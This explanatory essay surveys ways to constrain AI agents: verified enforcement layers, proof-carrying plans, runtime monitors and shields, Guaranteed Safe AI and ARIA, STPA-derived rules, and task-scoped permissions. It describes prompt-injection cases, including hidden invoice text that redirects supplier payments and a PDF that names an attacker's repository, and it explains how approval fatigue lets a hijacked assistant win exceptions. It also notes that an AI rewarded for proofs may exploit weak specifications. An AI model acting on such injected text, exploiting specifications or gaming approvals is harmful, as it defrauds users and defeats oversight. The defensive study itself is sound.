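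*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on seL4's existing proofs. The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems that it hadn't seen in training. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems. The model had to write each proof in one attempt, without feedback from the proof checker. People had already stated the theorems and supplied the relevant definitions.

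In a much larger project later in the year, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days, including the development of a new proof framework.

If both researchers worked on it throughout, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the part of the original proof that was specific to seL4. The two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers the start-up code, several processors working at once and the machine code, which the 2009 proof left out. But it doesn't show that programs can't leak data to each other, or that the system will ever produce any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output, because their theorem about permitted output could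 also be true of a system that prints nothing.

The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines for the proof, or about 190 for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read most of them, because the proof assistant Rocq checks them. To understand the final theorem, a person needs to read 4,627 lines of definitions, plus an existing description of the processor. An agent might have filled a gap in the proof with an unproven assumption, so the researchers have Rocq list every assumption behind the theorem.

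The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. In one of them, the count of a file's names could wrap around to a negative value, as in the example of the 21-million-euro payment, which could crash the kernel.

People still did much of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, helped design its intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Hickey (2026) claims a more ambitious result in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*. He says that in five weeks he directed AI agents that built and verified a chain from application code through a compiler to a processor design, and that no person reviewed the proofs.

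An enforcement layer can be much smaller than a kernel. If these results hold up, the effort required for a proof will no longer be a good reason to leave a layer like the invoice assistant's unverified. Someone still has to read the specification, and the PocketFlow test shows why that person shouldn't rely on automatic checks alone.

### What a proof leaves open

The proof for the invoice assistant counts only payments that pass through the layer. If a program on the assistant's computer can reach the bank another way, s rises while t stays the same. Moon and Varshney state the same condition for their theorem and recommend combining a verified layer with a sandbox. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that became public in April 2026 and had existed for nearly a decade. It let a program gain rights it wasn't supposed to have.

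The specification also includes assumptions about the outside world, and these can be wrong. In the proof, a payment of a euros raises s by a. If the bank charges a fee of 15 euros for a foreign transfer, the firm can lose more than 5,000 euros in a day even though the layer works exactly as specified. The proof also depends on the clock being right. If, at noon, the computer's clock jumps forward to the next day, the layer resets the total, and the assistant can pay up to 10,000 euros in one real day. The proof does not show whether the owner chose the right rule.

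A compiler can introduce errors into code that has been proved correct. PocketFlow's guarantee depends on Dafny's translation into Python and on Python itself. For some configurations of seL4, an automatic tool checks the machine code against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The xv6 proof applies directly to the machine code.

Even a proof about machine code relies on a description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V processor design and found a bug in it. They also found that xv6 had worked only because the simulator its developers tested it on started in a different mode from the one the RISC-V specification requires. A processor can also have a manufacturing fault, and radiation can change a value in its memory.

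Security proofs usually don't cover timing. Neither the theorem about LLMbda programs nor seL4's confidentiality proof does, so machine-checked proofs of the enforcement layer and the kernel wouldn't stop the leak through delayed payments.

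## Checking or overriding the AI's output

The proofs about the enforcement layer cover code that rarely changes, but the AI may write a new program every day, and nobody has time to verify each one by hand. The owner could require the AI to submit a proof with each program and have a small checker test it. An AI that steers a car can't write a proof before every turn of the wheel, but a simple controller can monitor the AI and take over before it causes a crash. Both designs let an unreliable AI do difficult work without making it part of the trusted base.

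### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code* at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. One of their test cases was the packet filter, a small program that picks out certain network traffic. For speed, users want their filters to run inside the kernel, where a faulty or hostile one could crash the machine. Under Necula and Lee's scheme, anyone may supply a filter if a proof of its safety comes with it:

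1. The machine's owner publishes a policy. For example, a filter may read only the packet in front of it and write only to its own small area of memory.
2. The filter's author sends the program and a proof.
3. The machine derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether every step of the proof is valid and whether the proof establishes that formula.
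5. If the proof passes, the machine runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

The machine's owner doesn't have to trust the program's author or the network. If somebody alters the program on the way, the machine derives the formula from the altered version. It rejects the program unless the original proof also proves that formula, in which case the altered program is safe too.

The scheme works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some effort, but checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication.

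Suppose the invoice firm's layer accepts short payment programs if a proof shows that no run pays more than 600 euros. The assistant writes:

```
amount = read_total(invoice)
pay(supplier_17, amount)
```

The layer derives the formula "for every amount a that the invoice could contain, a ≤ 600". This is false, so no valid proof exists, and the assistant has to change the program:

```
amount = read_total(invoice)
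if amount <= 600:  pay(supplier_17, amount)
else:              ask(owner)
```

Now the formula is "for every a, if a ≤ 600, then a ≤ 600", which is trivial to prove. The program still compares the amount with the limit when it runs, and the proof ensures that the assistant didn't omit the comparison.

### A plan and its proof in Lean

Erik Meijer, a programming language specialist, was preparing slides for a talk when Claude Code wiped one of his source files. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of the talk, describes his proposed remedy. The model may only produce a plan, written as a program that other software can inspect, and a proof that the plan is safe. A trusted interpreter carries out the plan only after a checker has accepted the proof.

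The write-up includes a small example in Lean. Plans can contain three instructions: finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The policy forbids deletion, and it consists of two rules of proof:

- A plan that finishes with an answer is safe.
- A plan that reads a file is safe if the rest of the plan is safe for *every* text the file could contain.

No rule covers deletion, so although a model can write a plan that deletes a file, it can't prove that plan safe. The sample plan reads a file and reports the number of characters in it, and its proof applies each rule once. Because the second rule covers every possible text, instructions hidden in the file can't make this plan delete anything.

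AI Engineer points out that the proof doesn't establish that the plan should read this file or that the contents stay confidential. The proof also doesn't cover an interpreter that secretly deletes files while reading them.

Meijer's accident illustrates another gap. According to the error message on his slide, Claude Code ran a command that emptied the file without deleting it. If somebody added a "write" instruction to the example and a rule that treats writing as safe, a model could correctly prove that a plan contains no deletion, even if the plan destroyed Meijer's work by overwriting the file with empty text.

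### How often models succeed

A model that writes verified code usually submits a program, gets a report of what the verifier couldn't prove, and revises the program until the verifier accepts it. In Dafny, an automatic solver looks for the proof, so the model mainly has to supply the code and the hints the solver needs, such as invariants. In Lean, the model normally has to construct the proof itself, although Lean has some automation.

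The Vericoding benchmark of September 2025 tests whether models can write code that provably meets a given specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between the three, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When models only had to add proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the proof of the xv6 kernel suggests, so current rates are probably higher.

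A high score on such a benchmark doesn't rule out the problem from the PocketFlow test, a specification that demands too little. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In 2025, David Dalrymple was directing a research programme on AI and proofs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He argues in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that proofs are much harder to exploit than tests, because an AI has to show that its code is correct in all cases, not just the ones somebody thought of. He is right about missing test cases, but a proof doesn't protect against missing requirements. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to find the easiest program that an incomplete specification allows.

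### A simple controller in reserve

For systems that move, engineers often don't try to prove anything about the sophisticated controller. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but whose behaviour engineers understand
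- a switch that passes on the complex controller's commands only while the simple controller could still recover from their effects

Sha's example of the same principle is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software was new and whose backup used the control laws of the older 747. Engineers call such designs *runtime assurance*. An AI can replace the complex controller because the safety argument relies only on the simple controller, the switch and the sensors that supply their data.

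The invoice firm's enforcement layer is a special case in which the simple controller does nothing. Refusing a payment always keeps the day's total within the limit. But doing nothing isn't always safe. Suppose the bank will collect 3,000 euros in rent, and the account must never be overdrawn. The layer can move at most 1,000 euros a night from savings, so with two nights to go, the account must hold at least 1,000 euros. If it holds 1,200, the layer must refuse a bill for 400, even though the account could cover it. If it holds only 800, the rent will overdraw the account even if the layer refuses every bill.

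*Shields* apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced them to the field in a 2018 paper. Before each step, a shield either removes the dangerous actions from the program's options or replaces a dangerous choice with a safe one. Shields also work during training, when the program has learned little and its trial and error would otherwise include dangerous actions.

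A switch or a shield must act before harm is unavoidable, so its designers need to know which states still allow the system to stay safe.

### The set of states from which safety can be kept

Let F be the set of failure states, such as a collision or an overdrawn account. The *safe set* Ω contains every state from which some way of acting keeps the system out of F forever, whatever the environment does. An account with 800 euros two nights before the rent is due isn't in F yet, but it is already outside Ω.

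For a system with finitely many states, software can compute Ω by elimination:

1. Start with Ω₀, the set of all states outside F.
2. From Ωₖ, remove every state in which no available action is certain to lead to a state in Ωₖ. The rest is Ωₖ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

Each round removes at least one state, so the procedure ends. From any state that remains, at least one action is certain to lead to a remaining state. A shield that allows exactly these actions always has at least one to allow, and forbids no more than necessary.

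A physical system has infinitely many states, so engineers often use a formula with distances instead of a list. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in F. The value of a starting state s₀ is the smallest margin that ever occurs if the system does its best to stay safe:

V(s₀) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ).

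A "policy" here means a way of choosing actions. The safe set is the set of states with V ≥ 0.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated online shop, where an agent has to bring a cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout. It can remove at most five items. In one run the cart held seven, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. This is what the unprotected agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did:

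| Item removed | Lowest total still possible at checkout | V (50 minus that total) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $68.50 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $23.95 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $14.47 | $50.99 | −0.99 |
| $34.00 | $118.98 | −68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | −68.98 |

The agent failed at the third removal, two moves before the end. Until then it could have finished with the two cheapest items, but afterwards the best it could do was 99 cents over budget. Removing a $14.47 item doesn't look dangerous, so there would have been no reason for a filter that judged each action separately to block it.

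### Braking on a wet road

For a car that approaches an obstacle, a page of school physics gives the safe set. Suppose an AI drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The simple controller can brake at 5 m/s², but the brakes respond only after half a second, during which the car keeps its speed. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The switch therefore has to hand over control while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. At any other speed v, the required distance is 0.5v + v²/10.

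A proof that this is enough needs only one function. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, a the assumed braking rate, and

h = d − v² / (2a).

While the car brakes at rate a, the distance d shrinks by v metres per second, and the term v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate, so h doesn't change. If h is at least zero when braking starts, it stays at least zero, and d can't become negative. The function h is a *barrier certificate*. For a more complicated system, an AI might have to search for such a function for days, but a checker would again only have to confirm a few inequalities.

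Now suppose rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². The car needs

10 + 20² / (2 × 2.5) = 10 + 80 = 90 metres.

If the switch still hands over control at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The AI, the switch and the simple controller all work as designed, and the proof contains no error. But the proof only covers roads where the car can brake at 5 m/s², and on this road it can't.

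The designers can assume braking of 2.5 m/s² from the start. The guarantee then holds on every road where the car brakes at least that well, because better braking only increases h. On a dry road, though, the controller intervenes 40 metres earlier than necessary. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 m/s², which would require 210 metres. If the designers assumed nothing about the road, no distance would be enough, and the controller would never let the car move.

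### Learned guardrails for language-model agents

No equation of motion describes a mailbox or a web page, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate V from text. Their system, ReGuard, has a monitor that predicts whether an action will make failure unavoidable and a fallback that chooses a safer action when the monitor predicts that it will. Both learned by trial and error in simulations, from outcomes such as collisions. ReGuard can protect different agents without retraining.

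In the driving test, the model received a written description of the car's position and the obstacles and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard's fallback did all the steering, 77.3% of drives reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, reached the goal in 39.5% of drives and failed in 59.4%. A controller that received the exact positions instead of text reached the goal in 85.2% of drives and failed in 13.2%. Much of ReGuard's failure rate therefore comes from the difficulty of the course.

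A comparison monitor predicted only whether the *next* action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do. Pairing it with a good fallback barely improved the share of successful drives because the alarm came too late for any fallback to help, as in the shopping run, where the mistake came two moves before checkout.

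ReGuard can also give advice. In another test, it warned a driver simulated by a second language model, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in these tests and only had to phrase it persuasively.

In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and eight carts are too few to draw firm conclusions.

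These are improvements in a success rate. ReGuard's monitor is a language model, so it belongs to the trusted base. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues also need a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks people give to agents have none. At the invoice firm, such a simulator would have to model how suppliers react to late payments and odd emails.

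### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to give AI systems in general the kind of argument that works for the braking car. The approach has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. For the car, it consists of the equations of motion and the assumed braking rate.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Here, d must never be negative.
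- The *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. For the car, the certificate is h.

In the paper, each component can have weaker and stronger versions. A world model could be a simulator learned from data, a set of causal models audited by experts, or, in the strongest version, an abstraction derived from the laws of physics.

The proposal has drawn much criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the two most substantive critiques to be Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson's written critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

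One complaint is that supporters promise failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that this misdescribes the approach. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the verifier must then show that the real probability is no higher. This goal is more modest, but the calculated probability still comes from the world model. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance of ice to a road that freezes every January, the resulting crash rate will be badly wrong even if the verifier calculates it correctly.

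The more fundamental objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the task and the specification require. The braking proof, for example, doesn't need to include the colour of the car or the driver's mood. A model can also be deliberately imprecise. It can contain a range of braking rates instead of a single one, and the proof must then hold for every rate in that range. Researchers call this a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that the model includes everything that could really happen and possibly more.

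One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology, which the approach would need in order to guarantee that an AI doesn't exploit the people it talks to. The same commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where such proofs are possible.

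The example of the road supports both sides. A model that allows for everything is sound, but under it no action is provably safe, so the car could never drive. The proposal needs models that are broad enough to include reality and narrow enough to permit useful action. Engineers have such models for brakes, and to some extent for power grids. The only certainly sound model of how a supplier will respond to an email is that the supplier may do anything, and under that model the assistant couldn't send any email. I don't think the supporters have an answer to the question about psychology, and this matters because much of what people want from AI involves dealing with other people.

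Monitoring an AI while it runs seems useful even with a guarantee, although the first commenter, who considers such monitoring an excellent idea, thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The guarantee for the car depends on an assumption about the road, and a sensor that measures grip can reveal that the assumption no longer holds. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis for ARIA of May 2026, includes monitoring of this kind, which compares what the system observes with the mathematical model of its environment.

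Monitoring helps only if it detects the change early enough, though. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and detects the wet surface 70 metres from the obstacle, it has already left the safe set for wet roads and will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. To be sure of detecting the change in time, the designers need to know how suddenly a road can become slippery, which is again an empirical question.

### ARIA's programme

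Dalrymple started ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It is the largest attempt led by the paper's authors to put these ideas into practice. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control things like energy networks under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified *gatekeeper*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the planned proof certificates as arguments, which a machine can check efficiently, that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification.

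Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into modelling and proof tools that any AI can use.

ARIA later dropped the second round of funding for applications in the physical world and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is of limited use if anyone can run a comparable model without one. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international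 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Eight new projects, which share £22 million, are testing whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their subjects range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also reviews applications for a small number of further projects every quarter. The programme ends in late 2027.

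ARIA attributes the move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress and doesn't present it as a concession to its critics. Still, the programme has moved to the area where the objection about world models is weakest. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the processor's rules, and engineers can write both down almost completely. Even a commenter who considers most of the original proposal unworkable in the near future made an exception for software security. Verified components on a manned helicopter, including the seL4 kernel, also withstood sustained attacks by hired testers in an earlier American military research programme.

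Controlling physical systems is one of the programme's later goals. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. This is the Simplex architecture with a proof added. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the programme's funding goes to research on how people with conflicting interests could agree on a specification.

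## Where the rules come from and who may grant exceptions

A verified controller is only as good as its specification, and the invoice assistant's policy is likewise only as good as its rules. So far those rules have come from the owner, who thought of suppliers and a daily limit. She needs a way to find the rules she hasn't thought of, and someone has to decide what happens when a rule blocks a legitimate payment.

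### From losses to rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation, to derive rules for agents. STPA is used to find harm that arises from interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works properly.

The paper's example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send mail. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails Bob that it has moved the meeting because of the treatment. This happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

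The analysis goes like this:

1. List the people the system affects. Here they are the user and the other people at the user's meetings.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Bob values timely news, so a late notice is a loss.
3. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
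5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

The last step is the hardest, because enforcing "no private information in emails" would require the software to judge meaning. Doshi and colleagues replace that requirement with a rule on data flow. The details of an event are private to the people attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Bob isn't attending the treatment, so the software can keep its title out of emails to him without recognising that the title is embarrassing. The requirement to tell people about changes becomes a rule on the order of tool calls. Immediately after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

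Such rules can conflict. A strict version of the privacy rule blocks the agent from sending any mail after it lists the user's events. But the agent must list them to find a scheduling clash, so it could never send the notices the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model instead, or asking the user in doubtful cases.

The researchers have tested the design only as a model in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them, and harmless runs were still possible. The model assumes that tools label their data correctly. Labels are optional in the usual standard for connecting tools to agents, and the researchers want to make them compulsory.

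### One hazard of the invoice assistant

Full STPA also identifies hazards and unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. If the loss is the firm's money going to a thief, one hazard is that the register lists someone else's account for supplier 17, even though no money goes to that account until the next invoice is due.

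All the owner's rules treat the register as correct. The assistant can't change it, but the bookkeeper can, and the assistant may write to the bookkeeper. Hidden text in an invoice could make the assistant write, "Supplier 17 has a new bank account, please update the register." If the bookkeeper does so, the layer pays 400 euros to the thief without breaking any rule.

STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For a change to the supplier's account, they might look like this:

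| What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody takes the action when they shouldn't | The bookkeeper enters the thief's account because the assistant asked for it |
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | Supplier 17 closes its old account, but the register still lists it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The bookkeeper enters the new account and plans to phone the supplier afterwards |
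| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The bookkeeper corrects one of the supplier's two entries and goes home |

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the register lists only accounts that belong to the suppliers. The layer can't check who owns an account, so the owner needs rules that come close:

- **Data flow:** An account number from incoming mail may reach the bookkeeper only in a fixed form that names the sender and states that nobody has confirmed the number.
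- **Tool order:** After a change to a supplier's account, the layer pays nothing into the new account until the owner has recorded that she phoned the supplier, on a number the firm already had.
- **Response:** If the bank returns a payment, the layer pays nothing more into that account until the owner has confirmed it again.

The rule on tool order would stop this theft even if the bookkeeper believed the assistant's message. The layer only has to record whether each account is confirmed. It can't verify that the owner made the call, so she is part of the trusted base for this rule.

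The method makes omissions less likely, but it covers only losses that somebody thinks to list. A model could help list them, although *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool is also a safety-relevant system. Applying STPA to the tool revealed hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved errors.

### Fixed rules and rules for one task

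Rules from such an analysis normally apply to every task, and an administrator can set them once for everybody. Because the rules are fixed, people can read and test them in advance, and even prove things about them. But the right rule may depend on the person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This policy blocks a user who wants to book through a small travel service, and it still lets the agent send airlines the details of a user who never wants to share them.

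The right rule also depends on the task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) notes that people who write fixed policies have to foresee every purpose people will use a function for. The invoice firm's fixed policy allows payments of up to 5,000 euros a day, even when the owner only asks for a summary of her mail.

A system can instead derive tighter rules from each request. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe IntentCap, which issues a short-lived permission, or *lease*, for each operation. Every field in a lease must get its value from the right kind of source:

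| Source | What it may supply |
| --- | --- |
| The user's request | The goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the scope of its credentials |
| Documents and tool results | Observed values |

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named software repository, but hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository. The PDF may supply the text of the report but not its destination. To send the report, the agent needs a lease, a permission that covers one report and expires after use. A model proposes the lease, and ordinary code checks whether the user's request names the repository. The request doesn't name the attacker's repository, so the code refuses a lease for it.

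Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe one. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events that it should have refused (94%), so keeping the sources separate matters a great deal. These tests used recorded events. The researchers haven't yet measured how often complete attacks succeed, or tested attackers who adapt to how IntentCap labels sources and generates leases.

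Derived rules are only as precise as the request. If the owner writes "pay supplier 17's invoice, at most 600 euros", she fixes the payee and the ceiling, and hidden text can at worst raise a 400-euro payment to 600. If she writes "pay this morning's invoice", she hasn't named a payee, and the system may not take one from the invoice.

### Policies written by a model

A model can also write the whole policy. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed this for individual tasks, and *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rules that depend on what the agent has already done. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the model writes a policy that requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then allows it to pay only Acme, and only an amount from that list.

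Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and can fool any AI judge the policy uses, then checking whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacks mostly misused tools that the task needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks there, compared with 32.4% for the list.

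The policies reduced the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by only one to five out of 97, but writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average. Most of the remaining attacks worked through content that ordinary code can't judge, such as the wording of a message. Some were due to mistakes in the policy. In one case, the model specified which payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. In another, it restricted a parameter under the wrong name, which left the real one unrestricted. The model also made some policies too strict, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury".

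These mistakes matter in Sapien because its guarantee assumes that the policy-writing model faithfully turns the request into rules. This puts an untrusted model back in the trusted base. Three defences reduce the danger.

One approach is to write the policy before any model reads untrusted text. Sapien's policy model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an invoice can't influence it. This prevents attackers from shaping the policy, provided the documentation is honest, but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. The exception is when a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page. Sapien then leaves a gap in the policy, which the model fills after the agent has fetched the page. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the page. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the page, but otherwise a stranger may be writing part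 of the policy.

A fixed outer limit protects against mistakes as well. Let F be the set of actions that the owner's fixed policy allows, and G the set that the model's policy allows. If the layer permits an action only when both policies do, the permitted set is F ∩ G, and

F ∩ G ⊆ F

whatever the model writes. Suppose the model should have limited today's payment to 400 euros but wrote 4,000. The firm may lose 3,600 euros, but the money still goes to a registered supplier and the day's total stays within 5,000. The model is therefore outside the trusted base for the fixed limits and inside it for every tighter limit that only G contains.

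Ordinary code can also check the model's draft. IntentCap's checker rejects any lease that exceeds what the user authorised, and Progent's solver detects any change that would widen a policy. Comparing the draft with the tool descriptions would have caught the misnamed parameter. But such checks can't establish that the owner meant supplier 17 rather than 71. They also accept a policy that adds no restriction to F, much as a verifier accepts a specification that contains no requirements.

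IntentCap keeps its model out of the trusted base, but it has to trust the software that reads the user's authority from the request and labels the sources.

### What an approval is worth

If the limit for supplier 17 is 600 euros and a genuine bill for 700 arrives, someone has to make an exception. Most products ask the user. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer whose decisions they could hardly see or control.

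Frequent prompts lead to *approval fatigue*, in which users pay less attention as the prompts continue. Anthropic saw this among Claude Code users, who approved about 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%.

The share of dangerous requests that users block is better evidence of how carefully they review than their overall approval rate, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. According to the website Hyrax, testers in a study by Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

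If a user can lift a limit by approving a prompt, the limit holds only as long as the user refuses. If users block 5% of requests, an attacker who needs one approval gets it 95% of the time. A hijacked assistant can also choose when to ask, so it could request fifty harmless exceptions before the one the attacker needs.

Some users stop reading approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

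### Rarer prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, so that people take each question more seriously. Hyrax gives some evidence for this, reporting that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They apparently read the question when it covers a whole piece of work.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things.

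The people who set rules received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that decided on everything, but their block rate for unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 unwanted actions (67%), compared with 40% in the other group, yet they felt just as much in control.

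Yan can't say why people approved more. Nobody's money was at stake, and the categories were broad. Still, the "ask" setting imposes no limit, even though it looks like a cautious choice when a person selects it.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing mail to a certain recipient. But after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If the bookkeeper has clicked "yes" thirty times without reading, he will probably accept the proposed rule without reading it too.

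Claude Code now lets a model review most actions by default. Hyrax reports that the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, far more than the testers did, and that its performance didn't decline over a session. This is probably an improvement for a busy user, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Limits nobody can lift from a prompt

Anthropic recommends that administrators set absolute limits where an exception would require expertise the typical user doesn't have. Users can't override such a limit by answering an approval prompt.

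The disadvantage is that legitimate exceptions have to wait. If a new supplier demands payment today, the assistant can't pay it. The owner can still change the policy, but she should do so in a separate program that the assistant can't open or write to, and perhaps only with the bookkeeper's consent. The delay is useful because a thief would also make a fraudulent invoice look urgent.

This suits rules that rarely need exceptions and cause great harm when somebody lifts them wrongly, such as the supplier register. It is a poor fit for a limit of 600 euros per invoice, because genuine bills will sometimes exceed it and the owner can judge a single amount against the order. She could approve 700 euros for one invoice without changing the limit.

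### Holding actions back

The layer can also accept an action without carrying it out yet. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clear whether an action is reversible, and some systems treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that software can hold back, effects it can reverse afterwards, and effects it can't undo. It releases the irreversible ones only when the whole group of related actions is ready. If something fails before then, it discards what it has held back and reverses the rest where possible.

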